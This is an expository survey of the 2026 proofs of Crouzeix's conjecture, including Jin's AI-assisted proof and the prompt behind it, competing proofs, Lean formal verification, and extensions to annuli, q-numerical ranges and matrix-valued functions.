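The first proof groups boundary points according to the value of f. As a point travels once around the boundary, f(γ) travels around the unit circle one or more times, so it takes each value α at finitely many boundary points. Adding up the double-layer weights at these points, with an adjustment for the speed of f, gives a positive semidefinite matrix for each α. The average of these matrices over the circle is I, and their Fourier coefficients are ½(Tⁿ + gₙ(A)∗), which are the identities for all powers in another form. Luo tests the matrices on a vector built from x and y, Ty, …, Tⁿ⁻¹y. With βₙ = Re x∗Tⁿgₙ(A)x, the result is

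βₙ₊₁ ≤ κ(κ − 1)βₙ − (κ − 1)β₁ − κ(κ − 2).

If κ > 2, this inequality forces βₙ towards minus infinity, although the βₙ are bounded.

The second proof keeps the boundary points apart. At a boundary point σ it forms the defects

(f(σ)ʲI − Tʲ)(σI − A)⁻¹ for j = 0, 1, 2, ….

Luo applies the defect with index j + 1 to x, subtracts the defect with index j applied to y, and integrates the squared length of the difference, with the positive matrix Re(ν̄(σI − A)) as a weight. The result is a number Sⱼ ≥ 0. Expanding the square gives an exact formula,

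½Sⱼ = 2 − κ − a₁/κ + (κ − 1)aⱼ − (1 − 1/κ)aⱼ₊₁,

where aⱼ = Re x∗gⱼ(A)Tʲx. Multiplying by 1/κʲ and adding over all j makes the terms with aⱼ telescope:

Σ Sⱼ/(2κʲ) = −(κ − 2)(1 − a₁)/(κ − 1).

The number 1 − a₁ is positive because it is half of another such integral. If κ were greater than 2, the right side would be negative, but the left side is not. At κ = 2 the right side is zero, but Luo shows that S₁ is positive, so κ < 2. The inequality at the end of the lemma's proof does not rule out κ = 2, since it becomes 0 ≤ 0 there.

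*Two Boundary-Certificate Proofs of the Crouzeix Theorem* points out that the two sequences are the same. Tʲ and gⱼ(A) commute, so βⱼ = aⱼ. Since Eₙ = gₙ(A), they are also the numbers mₙ in the lemma. The lemma is even closer to the second proof. When |f| = 1 on the boundary, the upper bound on ‖u‖² in the lemma's proof is an equality, and substituting it into the inequality for κmₙ − mₙ₊₁ gives exactly Luo's formula with Sⱼ ≥ 0 in place of the value of Sⱼ. The first proof gives a different inequality with faster growth. In the hypothetical case κ = 2.2 and m₁ = −0.5, this inequality gives m₃ < −2.90, compared with −2.26 for the other two arguments.

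A later paper, *A short proof of the complete Crouzeix inequality in dimension three* (Looi, 2026), uses the same sequence. For a single function f, it sets v = f̄·Tx − 2x on the boundary and tracks qₙ = ‖v‖² + 2mₙ, where the norm is an integral against half the double-layer density. If κ > 2, then q₁ ≤ 4 − κ² < 0, and completing a square gives qₙ₊₁ ≤ 2qₙ. The qₙ therefore have no lower bound, which is again impossible. Using the factor 2 instead of κ shortens the algebra.

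### One combination short, or hard to find?

Lorist and Schwenninger had used AI as well. According to the disclosure in their paper, they worked with GPT-5.6 Sol Pro through ChatGPT on 25 and 26 July 2026. They had it review the earlier approaches to 1 + √2 and look for a possible improvement in estimates involving the powers fⁿ. A key observation from these exchanges concerned the size of

Φ(fⁿ⁺¹)∗Tx − κΦ(fⁿ)∗x.

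In the lemma's notation this is zₙ = V∗(Q∗)ⁿu, and the observation was that one quantity, already known from work on m₁, controls it for every n. This observation led to a preliminary result, from which they abstracted the lemma. They state that they developed, verified and wrote the final proof themselves, and that they learned of Jin's preprint on 28 July, after the exchanges with the model.

"We only put in the final piece," Schwenninger told Martin ter Denge in *UT researcher cracks 20-year-old maths problem*. He traced the work back about ten years, to a conference in San José where he found a simpler derivation of Crouzeix and Palencia's constant. In July 2026, Lorist showed him results from ChatGPT that fitted the insights they had gathered since then. The essay from Washington University in St. Louis discusses a similar explanation, that the problem was "ripe" because the mathematics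 existed but had yet to be combined in the right way.

The proofs support this as far as the tools are concerned. Crouzeix's 2007 estimate ‖g(A)‖ ≤ 9.08 already bounds all the errors Eₙ, and the rest of the lemma consists of completing a square and summing a geometric series. The general strategy also had a precedent. Lorist and Schwenninger cite Jean Esterle's proof of the zero-two law for cosine functions as a loose inspiration. That proof also combines an algebraic identity with a norm inequality to turn a rough estimate into a sharp one.

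But a short proof can still be hard to find. The best proven universal constant stayed at 1 + √2 (about 2.414) until July 2026, although the square of f alone would have lowered it to 2.206, using facts that were all in print by 2020. It was natural for specialists to look for a proof that m₁ ≥ 0, and nothing in the case n = 1 suggests that a negative m₁ becomes harmless once m₂ and m₃ are included. The essay likewise suggests that the missing resource may have been search, which a model can do more broadly than a person.

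The proofs that appeared in the summer of 2026 are weaker evidence that the problem was easy than they may seem. Jin's discovery was separate from Lorist and Schwenninger's, but both relied on versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, so their timing may reflect the arrival of that model more than the state of the field. Luo credits GPT-5.6 Sol with substantive contributions to both of his proofs, which came after the preprints by Jin and by Lorist and Schwenninger were public. Most plausibly, the last step was small, but specialists had no good way of telling which small step to take.

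## How the proof was found, revised and checked

GPT-5.6 Sol produced the missing step in a run of about 16 hours, during which Jin did not intervene. To prepare, Jin had written a long prompt and done some work on the boundary integral.

### From geology to the boundary kernel

Jin studied geology at Peking University and then earned a medical doctorate at Peking Union Medical College. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *中国医生用GPT-5.6破解22年数学难题，Crouzeix本人确认正确* (2026) that his formal training in mathematics ended with the basic courses for science and engineering students. He taught himself the rest. He encountered matrix analysis through research on transcranial ultrasound, which sends sound waves through the skull, and came across the conjecture while reading further.

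Jin is also the author of *Degeneracy of the Operator-Valued Poisson Kernel Near the Numerical Range Boundary*, whose third version dates from 11 February 2026, five and a half months before the proof. For a boundary point σ with outward normal ν, it studies the matrix

P = Re(ν(σI − A)⁻¹),

which is π times the double-layer density per unit of arclength. The smallest eigenvalue of P depends on the support gap δ. This is the distance between the tangent line at σ and the parallel line that touches W(A) on the same side. Jin proves that this eigenvalue lies between δ/‖σI − A‖² and δ · ‖(σI − A)⁻¹‖². For J = [0 1; 0 0] and the point σ = 1 on the unit circle, δ is ½ and P is [1 ½; ½ 1]. The smallest eigenvalue is ½, and the two bounds are about 0.19 and 1.31.

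Two parts of this preprint reappear in the proof: the congruence that shows the density is positive semidefinite, and the family of regions Ω_ε around W(A). In February Jin had worked out that the support gap is exactly ε at every point on the boundary of Ω_ε. None of the results he announced in the preprint bounds f(A), and he cited 1 + √2 as the best known constant. So he already knew the classical half of the argument in detail when he turned to the model for the other half.

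### The prompt and the run

Jin adapted his prompt for Crouzeix's conjecture from one that OpenAI had recently used with GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem that had been open for more than half a century. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, OpenAI's prompt told the model not to give up.

This detail comes from a commentary in SIAM News by Alex Townsend of Cornell University and Anne Greenbaum of the University of Washington. China Newsweek summarises the commentary and interviews both mathematicians in 网易's *协和医院医生，攻克22年数学难题* (2026). Jin ran the prompt in ChatGPT Work, a mode in which the model can work on one task for hours without supervision. In his task description, he barred the model from using the internet, earlier conversations, other projects and local files. The model therefore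 could not look up a proof or read Jin's notes, although it still had whatever it had learned about the problem in training.

Brett Wick gives the fullest account of the prompt in the essay from Washington University in St. Louis. Jin asked for separate "approach families", meaning distinct lines of attack, and did not allow one attractive idea to take over the search. The model had to drop any approach that only reduced the conjecture to a missing lemma of the same difficulty. That rule suits this problem well, since the sign condition m ≥ 0 for extremal pairs, for example, was a tempting target but does not hold for every matrix.

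Other instructions concerned checking. The model divided the work among agents, instances of the model with their own subtasks, and some had to look for gaps, circular reasoning, unjustified assumptions and false intermediate claims in the arguments of others. Each agent had to deliver a lemma, an equation, a construction or a counterexample, rather than just report that its approach looked promising.

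When a round of attempts failed, the model had to start another, and it could reopen an abandoned approach only if it had something new to add. The task ended only when a complete proof had passed the checks, so a partial result, such as a constant of 2.2, would not have been enough.

Jin told Townsend that the run that finally produced the proof took 16 hours. His wording leaves open whether earlier runs had failed. Townsend does not know in detail what happened during the run, and Jin declined requests for an interview. 凤凰网 reports that the model tried and discarded tens of thousands of hypotheses, but gives no source. Jin's public GitHub repository is better evidence, since it contains the task description and the ChatGPT conversations, with private details removed.

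The new model may have mattered as much as the prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol came out on 9 July, according to 网易, 18 days before Jin's first version. Townsend had tried for a year, without success, to get ChatGPT to prove the conjecture. He noticed that GPT-5.6 was clearly better at mathematics than GPT-5.5, and suspects that Jin's route became possible only with the newer model.

### Who contributed which idea

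In the current version of *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set*, Jin credits ChatGPT with two ideas: sampling the Herglotz kernel at scaled conjugate eigenvalues, with the scale ½ for the numerical range, and adding a sample at the origin to cancel the correction term. He points to the formulas that use these ideas. ChatGPT also helped with the exposition, bibliography and typesetting. Jin takes full responsibility for the correctness of the mathematics.

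This statement leaves open where several steps came from, including the use of the function (1 + wf)/(1 − wf) and the comparison of the two weighted Gramians. The model probably produced some version of these too, because Jin did not intervene and the prompt allowed the run to end only with a complete proof. Readers can check this against the conversations in the repository.

According to NetEase (网易), Crouzeix attributes the breakthrough mainly to AI but stresses that Jin understood the conjecture. In their commentary, as quoted by the blogger Kottke, Townsend and Greenbaum similarly write of an AI system "contributing the decisive idea". Ryan O'Loughlin of the University of Reading, who has worked on the conjecture since 2021, compares the proof to a ten-piece jigsaw puzzle in which earlier research had placed nine pieces and AI added the last. He thinks that people might have found a proof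 within five years without AI.

Jin also thanks Elijah Winners for the "auxiliary-basis simplification" in the proof of the completion theorem. The auxiliary matrix is B, which lets T = f(B) have repeated eigenvalues. The theorem could be stated without B by requiring T itself to have distinct eigenvalues and letting the correction term be a function of T∗. The algebra would be the same, but the approximation at the end would need an extra step.

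For example, if f(z) = z² and B has eigenvalues ½ and −½, then T has the eigenvalue ¼ twice. Moving the first eigenvalue of B to 0.51 separates the eigenvalues of T into 0.2601 and 0.25. Such a small change is always possible when f is not constant, and the constant case is trivial. The auxiliary basis makes this step unnecessary, so Winners's suggestion makes the proof shorter and easier to check, but the theorem does not depend on it.

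### Four versions in twelve days

Jin posted four versions between 27 July and 7 August. 网易 reports that the first contained the decisive cancellation and credited it to ChatGPT, but explained it only briefly. The fourth version gives the cancellation in full, including the sample points, the vectors and the partial fractions. Winners's simplification was probably added during these revisions, since there had to be a longer argument to simplify.

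The fourth version also states the completion theorem more generally than the conjecture requires. The density can have any mass m ≥ 2, and the conclusion becomes ‖T‖ ≤ m. This m is unrelated to the sign condition. For m > 2, the inequality for P̂ and Ŷ has the additional term (m − 2)(P̂² − P̂), and the sample points are λ̄ᵢ/m. A reader checking only Crouzeix's conjecture can set m = 2 from the start, which makes the additional term zero and reduces the proof to the one described above.

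### An instruction that could invite a false proof

Wick objects to one sentence of the prompt, in which Jin told the model to assume that "a complete affirmative proof exists". He recognises that this was meant to prevent the model from just summarising partial results and reporting that the problem is open, as a model easily can when given a famous conjecture. But a conjecture may be false, or its proof may be beyond the reach of the search. If the model can finish only by delivering a proof, it may accept an argument with a subtle gap.

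Wick would instead accept a proof, a counterexample, or a precise description of the obstruction. To describe the obstruction, the model would have to identify the exact statement at which several independent approaches get stuck. A counterexample to Crouzeix's conjecture would have been easy to check, because it would consist of one matrix and one polynomial. A careful computation of ‖p(A)‖ and the maximum of |p| on W(A) would confirm or refute it.

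During his year of attempts, Townsend sometimes received an argument from ChatGPT that looked complete but contained an error. Checks within the run reduce the risk of such errors, but the same model writes the proof and looks for flaws in it, so it may overlook the same mistake twice.

Independent checking answers the objection for this theorem. If every step follows from the previous ones, it does not matter what the model had to assume to keep searching. But checking one successful proof cannot show how often the same prompt would produce a convincing but false one. To find out, Wick proposes running several versions of the search on the same problem: one with the original prompt, one without the assumption, one in which an expert chooses the approach families, and one in which much of the effort goes to finding counterexamples.

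### The experts' reading

Townsend came across the proof through ChatGPT on 30 July, when he tried the conjecture again, this time with internet access. The model returned a link to Jin's preprint and a comment that it had found no errors. At first he wondered why, if the sampling step was true, nobody had found it in all these years. He rederived the argument with pen and paper, ran some numerical tests and spent several hours on the cancellation alone.

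When he was about 90 percent sure, he wrote to Greenbaum and a few other colleagues and asked each to check the proof separately. They used different approaches, and all accepted it. Greenbaum and Crouzeix worked through it from the beginning. "I am very satisfied, my conjecture has become a theorem," Crouzeix wrote to China Newsweek on 20 August, according to the magazine's Chinese translation.

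These readers were especially likely to notice a mistake. Crouzeix had developed much of the theory behind the boundary integral, and Greenbaum had spent years testing the conjecture numerically and proving special cases. They already knew the classical half of the proof, and the new half is short enough to redo in an afternoon. They could also confirm that Jin had proved the conjecture as Crouzeix intended it, which a computer check can't do by itself.

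Townsend began reading eight days before the fourth version appeared. The cancellation he tested was already in the first version, so the timing matters little for the conjecture. But the further theorems at the end of the current text need their own checks.

The proof by Lorist and Schwenninger confirms the theorem without confirming Jin's argument, so the constant 2 would stand even if someone found a gap in that argument's sampling step. The best outside test on paper of the argument itself is the calculation by Åhag and colleagues mentioned above, which leads to the same matrix inequality.

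### What the Lean checks certify

Jin's repository also contains a formal proof in Lean 4, with a report on the axioms it uses. Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks every inference and rejects any proof that depends on an error a referee can miss, such as a wrong sign or an unproved case.

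Luo has published two further Lean developments, one for each proof in *Two Boundary-Certificate Proofs of the Crouzeix Theorem*. Both prove the same formal statement, which covers polynomials and rational functions of matrices of every finite size. They do not cover operators on infinite-dimensional spaces or matrix-valued functions.

A Lean file can compile without being a complete proof. The command "sorry" fills a gap that the author has yet to close, and an author can also declare a new axiom that assumes the very thing to be proved. Another command, "native_decide", relies on compiled code that the kernel does not check. Luo's scripts reject all of these. The kernel reports that both developments use only three axioms, which are standard in Lean's mathematical library:

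- "propext" makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- "Classical.choice" is a form of the axiom of choice.
- "Quot.sound" makes equivalent elements equal when one passes to a quotient.

Both developments import Jin's Lean package for basic facts about numerical ranges, functions of matrices, contour integrals and compactness, so they are not fully independent of his. Neither uses his theorem with the constant 2. For the second proof, Luo also uses a script to trace everything the final statement depends on. The script rejects the development if it finds Jin's completion theorem, his weighted Gramians or any part of Luo's first proof. The second formal proof does not use Jin's new step, though O'Loughlin told China Newsweek that Luo's paper essentially reworks Jin's proof and adds little that is new.

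Luo's Lean code differs from the written paper in places. Where the paper uses Schur's algorithm to replace the polynomial, the code partly uses limits of finite Blaschke products. The Lean kernel has therefore checked a proof of the theorem, but not every step in the paper. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote substantial parts of the code, but this does not affect the result of the check, because the kernel checks every proof in the same way.

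A human reader still has to compare the formal statement with the conjecture. Mistakes in such statements are common enough that *Formal Conjectures*, a project that collects conjectures in Lean, invites corrections of "misformalisations" on its Reservoir page. A mistake that makes the statement false does little harm, since nobody will be able to prove it. Mistakes that make the statement weaker than the conjecture are dangerous, because the kernel will then accept a proof that doesn't establish the conjecture.

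One thing to check is which norm the Lean statement uses. Lean's library offers several for matrices, including the largest modulus of an entry. The conjecture uses the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector. For the matrix [0.6 1.6; 0 −0.6], the entry norm is 1.6 and the conjecture's norm is 1.8. The entry norm never exceeds the conjecture's norm, so a bound on the entry norm would prove less.

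The definition of W(A) must use only vectors of length 1. If it also allowed shorter vectors, the numerical range of the identity matrix I would be the whole segment from 0 to 1 instead of the point 1. For p(z) = 1 − z, the maximum of |p| on the numerical range would then be 1 instead of 0, and the theorem would only bound the norm of p(I) by 2, although p(I) = 0.

A reader should also look for extra hypotheses. For example, requiring A to have distinct eigenvalues would exclude J, for which the constant 2 is exact. The same constant 2 also has to work for matrices of every size and polynomials of every degree.

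All this takes far less time than reading the formal proof, because it covers only one statement and the definitions behind it. The definitions in Jin's package deserve particular care. Luo's developments build on that package, so a mistake in its definition of the numerical range could affect all three formal proofs.

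## What else the argument proves, and where it stops

Jin's completion theorem applies to any positive-real function H of the right algebraic form, whether or not H comes from the numerical range, so every other way of constructing such a function gives another theorem. *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* uses this to find the best constant in several related problems. The method fails for matrix-valued functions, which needed a different argument.

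### Layers of larger mass

Let B be a matrix with distinct eigenvalues, all lying in a compact set K. Consider functions h that are continuous on K and holomorphic inside it. A positive layer of mass m is a bounded linear map P from these functions to matrices with three properties:

- P(1) = mI.
- If Re h ≥ 0 on K, then Re P(h) ⪰ 0.
- The defect P(h) − h(B) is always a function of B∗.

*The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* proves, more generally, that such a layer with m ≥ 2 implies ‖f(B)‖ ≤ m · max |f| on K. For the numerical range, P is 2Φ and m is 2.

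The proof follows the case m = 2 with H(w) = P(c)/m, where c is again (1 + wf)/(1 − wf). With the sample points λ̄ᵢ/m, the weights in P̂ and Q̂ are powers of 1/m² and 1/m. For a unit vector e with P̂e = αe, and with y = e∗Ŷe, the eigenvector test becomes

0 ≤ 2(m/(m − 1) − α)y + (m − 2)α(α − 1), where y ≥ (m − 1)(α − 1).

If α ≤ m/(m − 1), then α ≤ 2, because m ≥ 2. Otherwise the factor in front of y is negative, so replacing y by its lower bound can only increase the right side. The right side then simplifies to m(α − 1)(2 − α), and again α ≤ 2. The limit on P̂ is therefore 2 for every m. Since T∗T has weight 1/m² in P̂, we get ‖T‖ ≤ m.

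### The annulus

Let R > 1, and let A be an invertible matrix with ‖A‖ ≤ R and ‖A⁻¹‖ ≤ R. Its eigenvalues lie in the annulus 1/R ≤ |z| ≤ R. Jin proves that

‖f(A)‖ ≤ 2 · max |f(z)| over z in the annulus

for every rational function f without poles there.

This does not follow from the theorem on the numerical range, because W(A) can cover the hole. For example, A = [0 ½; 2 0] is its own inverse and has norm 2. Its numerical range is a filled ellipse centered at 0 with half-axes 1.25 and 0.75, so the theorem does not apply to f(z) = 1/z.

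Take a matrix B with distinct eigenvalues and with ‖B‖ and ‖B⁻¹‖ below R. For a boundary point σ with outward normal ν, write Z = σI − B. The usual double-layer density, per unit of arclength, is

D = (1/2π) Z⁻¹(νZ∗ + ν̄Z)(Z⁻¹)∗.

On the outer circle ν = σ/R, and multiplying out ZZ∗ gives

D = (1/2πR) [I + Z⁻¹(R²I − BB∗)(Z⁻¹)∗].

On the inner circle the normal points into the hole, so ν = −Rσ and

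D = (R/2π) [−I + Z⁻¹(BB∗ − R⁻²I)(Z⁻¹)∗].

The norm conditions on B and B⁻¹ put BB∗ between R⁻²I and R²I, so both products with Z⁻¹ are positive semidefinite. But the term −I on the inner circle, where the boundary is not convex as seen from the annulus, can make the density negative. For instance, if B is the number 1 and R = 2, the density at σ = −½ is about −0.21.

Jin removes the I from both formulas. This subtracts I/(2πR) from the density on the outer circle, which has length 2πR, and adds RI/(2π) to the density on the inner circle, which has length 2π/R. The resulting changes in total mass, −I and +I, cancel, so the total is still 2I. The modified density is positive semidefinite everywhere, and in the example it is about 0.11 at σ = −½.

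The change also has no effect on the integral of a holomorphic function h. It subtracts the average of h over the outer circle and adds the average over the inner one, and both averages equal the constant term of the Laurent series of h. Hence

∫ h D̃ ds = h(B) + (companion of h at B)∗,

where D̃ is the modified density and the companion is the Cauchy transform of h̄ over both circles. The defect is a function of B∗, so the general theorem with m = 2 gives the bound for B. To reach every matrix A, Jin first enlarges R slightly, then approximates A by matrices with distinct eigenvalues, and finally lets the larger radius return to R.

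To extend the estimate from matrices to operators, Jin uses a theorem of McCullough and Pascoe to represent A by an operator on a larger space. This operator scales lengths by exactly R on one subspace and 1/R on its orthogonal complement. A result of Exel and Loring then reduces the estimate for such operators to matrices. The compression that extended the numerical-range theorem to operators does not work here, because projecting A onto a subspace may not keep its inverse bounded by R.

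*A general framework for universal bounds on the analytic functional calculus* (Putinar and Tsikalas, 2026) traces the question of the best constant for these operators back to Allen Shields. Badea, Beckermann and Crouzeix obtained an earlier bound of 2 + 2/√3, about 3.15. Lorist and Schwenninger also obtained a bound of 2 from their lemma.

### Weighted shifts show that 2 is optimal

For the lower bound, Jin uses a cyclic shift W on a space with 2n basis vectors e₀, …, e₂ₙ₋₁. W sends each basis vector to a multiple of the next, and the last to a multiple of e₀. The first n multipliers are R and the other n are 1/R, so ‖W‖ = ‖W⁻¹‖ = R.

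Applying W to e₀ n times uses only the weights R and gives Rⁿeₙ. Going backwards n times from e₀ divides by 1/R at each step, and the result is again Rⁿeₙ. So for

g(z) = R⁻ⁿ(zⁿ + z⁻ⁿ)

we have g(W)e₀ = 2eₙ, and ‖g(W)‖ is at least 2. The maximum of |g| on the annulus is only 1 + R⁻²ⁿ. The ratio is therefore at least 2/(1 + R⁻²ⁿ), which tends to 2 as n grows.

The matrix [0 ½; 2 0] is the case R = 2, n = 1, and it gives a ratio of 1.6. With R = 2 and n = 5, the ratio is already 1.998. A thin annulus needs larger matrices to get close to 2. For R = 1.1, the ratio reaches 1.957 at n = 20.

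### Operators of class C_ρ and q-numerical ranges

An operator A belongs to the class C_ρ if there is a unitary operator U on a larger Hilbert space such that, for every k ≥ 1, Aᵏ is ρ times the compression of Uᵏ to the original space. C₁ consists of the operators of norm at most 1, and C₂ of those with numerical range in the closed unit disk.

When ρ > 2, the double-layer density on the unit circle can have negative eigenvalues, but none below −(ρ − 2)/2π. Adding ((ρ − 2)/2π)I restores positivity and raises the mass from 2 to ρ. The defect grows by (ρ − 2)h(0)I, which is a function of B∗. The general theorem then gives the constant ρ for the closed disk. The matrix ρJ belongs to the class, and f(z) = z shows that no smaller constant works. Okubo and Ando proved this bound in 1975, so Jin contributes a new proof here.

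The result on q-numerical ranges is new. For a number q with 0 < |q| ≤ 1, let W_q(A) be the set of all y∗Ax with unit vectors x and y such that y∗x = q. Dividing this set by q gives the scaled q-numerical range Ω_q(A), which equals W(A) for q = 1 and grows as |q| decreases. O'Loughlin and Rani proposed a conjecture for its best constant for polynomials. Jin proves it, also for rational functions, and the constant is

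C_q = max {1, 2|q|/(1 + √(1 − |q|²))}.

The bound falls quickly from 2 at q = 1 to about 1.25 at q = 0.9, and it is 1 for |q| ≤ 0.8. The proof uses the fact that Ω_q(A) contains the numerical ranges of many matrices besides A. Let S stretch one direction by the factor ϰ = (1 + √(1 − |q|²))/|q| and leave all orthogonal directions unchanged. Then W(SAS⁻¹) lies in Ω_q(A), whichever direction S stretches. The theorem on the numerical range bounds functions of each of these matrices by 2. Jin composes f with a suitable Möbius map of the disk, then chooses the direction so that the stretching reduces the bound from 2 to 2/ϰ.

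### The abstract conjecture

The Crouzeix–Palencia argument uses so little about matrices that Clouâtre, Ostermann and Ransford looked for a version without any numerical range. They replaced the functions on a region by a uniform algebra 𝒜, which is a closed algebra of continuous functions on a compact set that contains the constants. Instead of f ↦ f(A), they took any bounded homomorphism θ from 𝒜 to matrices with θ(1) = I. Any antilinear map α from 𝒜 to itself with α(1) = 1 and ‖α‖ ≤ 1 can take the place of the map from f to its companion. Their conjecture is that if

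‖½(θ(h) + θ(α(h))∗)‖ ≤ max |h| for every h in 𝒜,

then ‖θ(h)‖ ≤ 2 · max |h|. If one drops the condition α(1) = 1, the best constant is 1 + √2. The extremal example has α(1) = −1, like the example with two separate disks above.

Jin's general theorem covers the case where all the matrices θ(h) share an eigenbasis. Here P(h) = θ(h) + θ(α(h))∗, which has mass 2. For any unit vector x, the functional h ↦ ½x∗P(h)x has norm 1 and maps 1 to 1, so it averages h with nonnegative weights. P therefore preserves nonnegative real parts. The defect is θ(α(h))∗, and B can be any matrix that is diagonal in that eigenbasis and has distinct eigenvalues.

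This leaves out homomorphisms such as h ↦ h(0)I + h′(0)J, whose values have no common eigenbasis. For the numerical range, one can replace A by a nearby matrix B. But an abstract homomorphism does not come from a matrix that one could perturb, and there is no obvious substitute in a general uniform algebra.

On 1 September 2026, Badea and colleagues proved the whole conjecture with the Lorist–Schwenninger lemma, which needs no eigenbasis. They apply the lemma to θ(f)∗, as they do to T∗ for the numerical range. The errors θ(α(fⁿ))∗ commute with θ(f)∗ because multiplication of functions is commutative, and they are bounded in n because θ and α are bounded. The theorem is slightly stronger than the conjecture because it allows α to have any finite norm and θ to take values in the operators on any Hilbert space.

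### Only disks attain the constant

The September preprint *Rigidity at the Extremal Crouzeix Constant* proves that a matrix attains the constant 2 only if its numerical range is a disk. Åhag and colleagues cite this theorem as Jin's.

Suppose |f| ≤ 1 on W(A) and T = f(A) has norm exactly 2. Let x be a unit vector with ‖Tx‖ = 2, and let y = Tx/2. The inequality P̂ ⪯ 2I implies T²x = 0, so Ty = 0. Applying the same inequality to A∗ gives T∗x = 0. Therefore T acts like 2J on the plane spanned by x and y.

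We integrate the nonnegative quantity (y − fx)∗D(y − fx) around the boundary of W(A), where an extremal f has modulus 1. The terms with y∗Dy and x∗Dx contribute 2 each. The mixed terms contribute −2 Re y∗(T + g(A)∗)x, which is −4 because y∗Tx = 2 and the g(A)∗ term is zero when T∗x = 0. The total is zero, so D(y − fx) = 0 at every boundary point.

The equation D(y − fx) = 0 determines the shape. The calculation is short if the boundary is smooth, has no straight pieces and contains no eigenvalue of A. At a boundary point σ, put w = (σI − A)⁻¹(y − fx). The factorisation of D gives

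Re(ν̄(σI − A))w = 0,

so w∗Aw/w∗w lies on the tangent line at σ and must be σ itself. Let

a(σ) = x∗(σI − A)⁻¹x and b(σ) = y∗(σI − A)⁻¹x.

Expanding w∗(σI − A)w = 0 gives fb = 2a on the boundary, and D(y − fx) = 0 then makes νa real there.

Let ψ(t) = rt + c₀ + c₁/t + c₂/t² + … be the conformal map from the outside of the unit disk to the outside of W(A), with r > 0.

1. The function tψ′(t) · a(ψ(t)) is holomorphic for |t| > 1 and tends to 1 at infinity. On the circle it is real, because tψ′ is a positive multiple of ν. So it is equal to 1 everywhere.
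2. Multiply the equation for w by x∗ and divide by fa. The result expresses the complex conjugate of ψ + tψ′ on the circle through a, b and the resolvent of A, and this expression is holomorphic and bounded for |t| > 1. The conjugate equals 2r/t + c̄₀ − c̄₂t² − 2c̄₃t³ − …, so c₂, c₃ and all later coefficients vanish. The boundary is an ellipse or a circle.
3. For such a curve, step 1 gives a(σ) = 1/√((σ − c₀)² − 4rc₁). But a(σ) is a rational function of σ, since it is built from the inverse of a matrix. Hence c₁ = 0, and W(A) is a disk.

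Åhag and colleagues also determine which polynomials attain the constant 2. If the disk is centred at 0, the polynomial must be a multiple of a power of z.

The theorem does not lower the constant for any class of matrices that comes close to the disk case. Åhag and colleagues describe a family of 3 × 3 matrices whose constants approach 2 even though their numerical ranges all have a straight boundary segment. Fixing the region does not lower the constant either, because for every filled ellipse, *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* gives matrices of growing size whose numerical ranges lie in it and whose constants tend to 2. These matrices have the form X + δX⁻¹, where X is a weighted shift like those for the annulus.

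### Where matrix-valued functions break both proofs

Now let F be a d × d matrix of functions fᵢⱼ, and let F(A) be the block matrix with blocks fᵢⱼ(A). The complete version of Crouzeix's conjecture, which he introduced in 2007, is

‖F(A)‖ ≤ 2 · max ‖F(z)‖ over z in W(A)

for every size d. Such bounds give information about the matrix itself. By a theorem of Paulsen, the closed unit disk has the constant K for all matrix-valued functions of an operator exactly when some S with ‖S‖·‖S⁻¹‖ ≤ K turns the operator T into one of norm at most 1, namely STS⁻¹. Bounds for scalar functions alone do not guarantee this.

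The double-layer density is still positive, and the companions still exist. The commutation in the proof by Lorist and Schwenninger fails, even for a constant function. If F(z) = J for all z and A is a single number, then T = J and the first error is E₁ = 2J∗ − J∗ = J∗. The products J∗J and JJ∗ are different, so E₁ does not commute with T. The bound is trivially true here, since ‖J‖ = 1, but it does not follow from the lemma. In general, the errors contain the adjoints of F's coefficient matrices, whereas T contains the matrices themselves.

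Jin's proof gets a little further before it fails. In the eigenbasis of B, F(B) is block diagonal with blocks F(βᵢ), and the correction term is also block diagonal, with an unknown d × d matrix Ψᵢ(w) for each eigenvalue βᵢ. With one sample point wᵢ for each βᵢ, a suitable vector at the origin still cancels every Ψᵢ(wᵢ).

The difficulty is choosing wᵢ. In the scalar proof, wᵢ is half the conjugate of f(βᵢ), which turns the known terms into weighted Gramians. In the complete version, F(βᵢ) is a matrix, but a sample point has to be a number. One could use a separate point for each eigenvalue of F(βᵢ), but Ψᵢ would then appear at several points, each with its own condition on the vector at the origin. That vector has only enough components to satisfy one set of conditions. The blocks F(βᵢ) also need not commute with one another. According to Åhag and colleagues, both papers state that their methods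 do not directly give the complete version.

### Matrices of size three

In August 2026, Åhag and colleagues proved the complete version for all matrices A of size at most 3 × 3 and matrix-valued functions F of any size. The 2 × 2 case was already known. They first treat functions with a single column or row. If |f₁|² + … + |f_q|² ≤ 1 on W(A), then the block column with entries f₁(A), …, f_q(A) has norm at most 2, and so does the corresponding row.

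Jin's sampling still works for a column because its entries are scalar functions of A and so commute. In the version above with sample points (w₁, …, w_q) in a higher-dimensional ball, w₁f₁ + … + w_qf_q replaces wf. This again gives a bound of the form P̂ ⪯ 2I. The term with weight 1/4ᵏ now contains all products of k of the functions.

A variational argument, which Hartz and McCarthy had used earlier in 2026, reduces the general case to columns and rows. The short proof that Looi dated 31 October shows it most clearly. Suppose the largest possible value c of ‖F(A)‖ exceeds 2. Let F attain it, with unit vectors ξ and η such that F(A)ξ = cη and F(A)∗η = cξ. For a unitary d × d matrix U and a small real number t, the function

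Fₜ = (F + tU)(I + tU∗F)⁻¹

still has norm at most 1 on the region. So the real part of η∗Fₜ(A)ξ has its maximum at t = 0. Setting its derivative to zero gives

(1 − c²) · Re η∗(U ⊗ I)ξ = 0,

where U ⊗ I is the block matrix with blocks uᵢⱼI. This is the matrix-valued counterpart of the calculation that gave x∗Tx = 0 for extremal pairs.

We split ξ into d vectors x₁, …, x_d of the same length as the columns of A, and split η into y₁, …, y_d in the same way. Since U can be any unitary matrix, every yᵢ is orthogonal to every xⱼ, so the span of the xⱼ is orthogonal to the span of the yᵢ. In a space of dimension 3, the two spans cannot both have dimension 2, so one of them is a line.

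If all the xⱼ are multiples of a single vector x, then F(A)ξ is a column of scalar functions of A applied to x, and its length is at most 2, which contradicts c > 2. If instead the yᵢ are all multiples of a single vector, transposing everything leads to the same contradiction.

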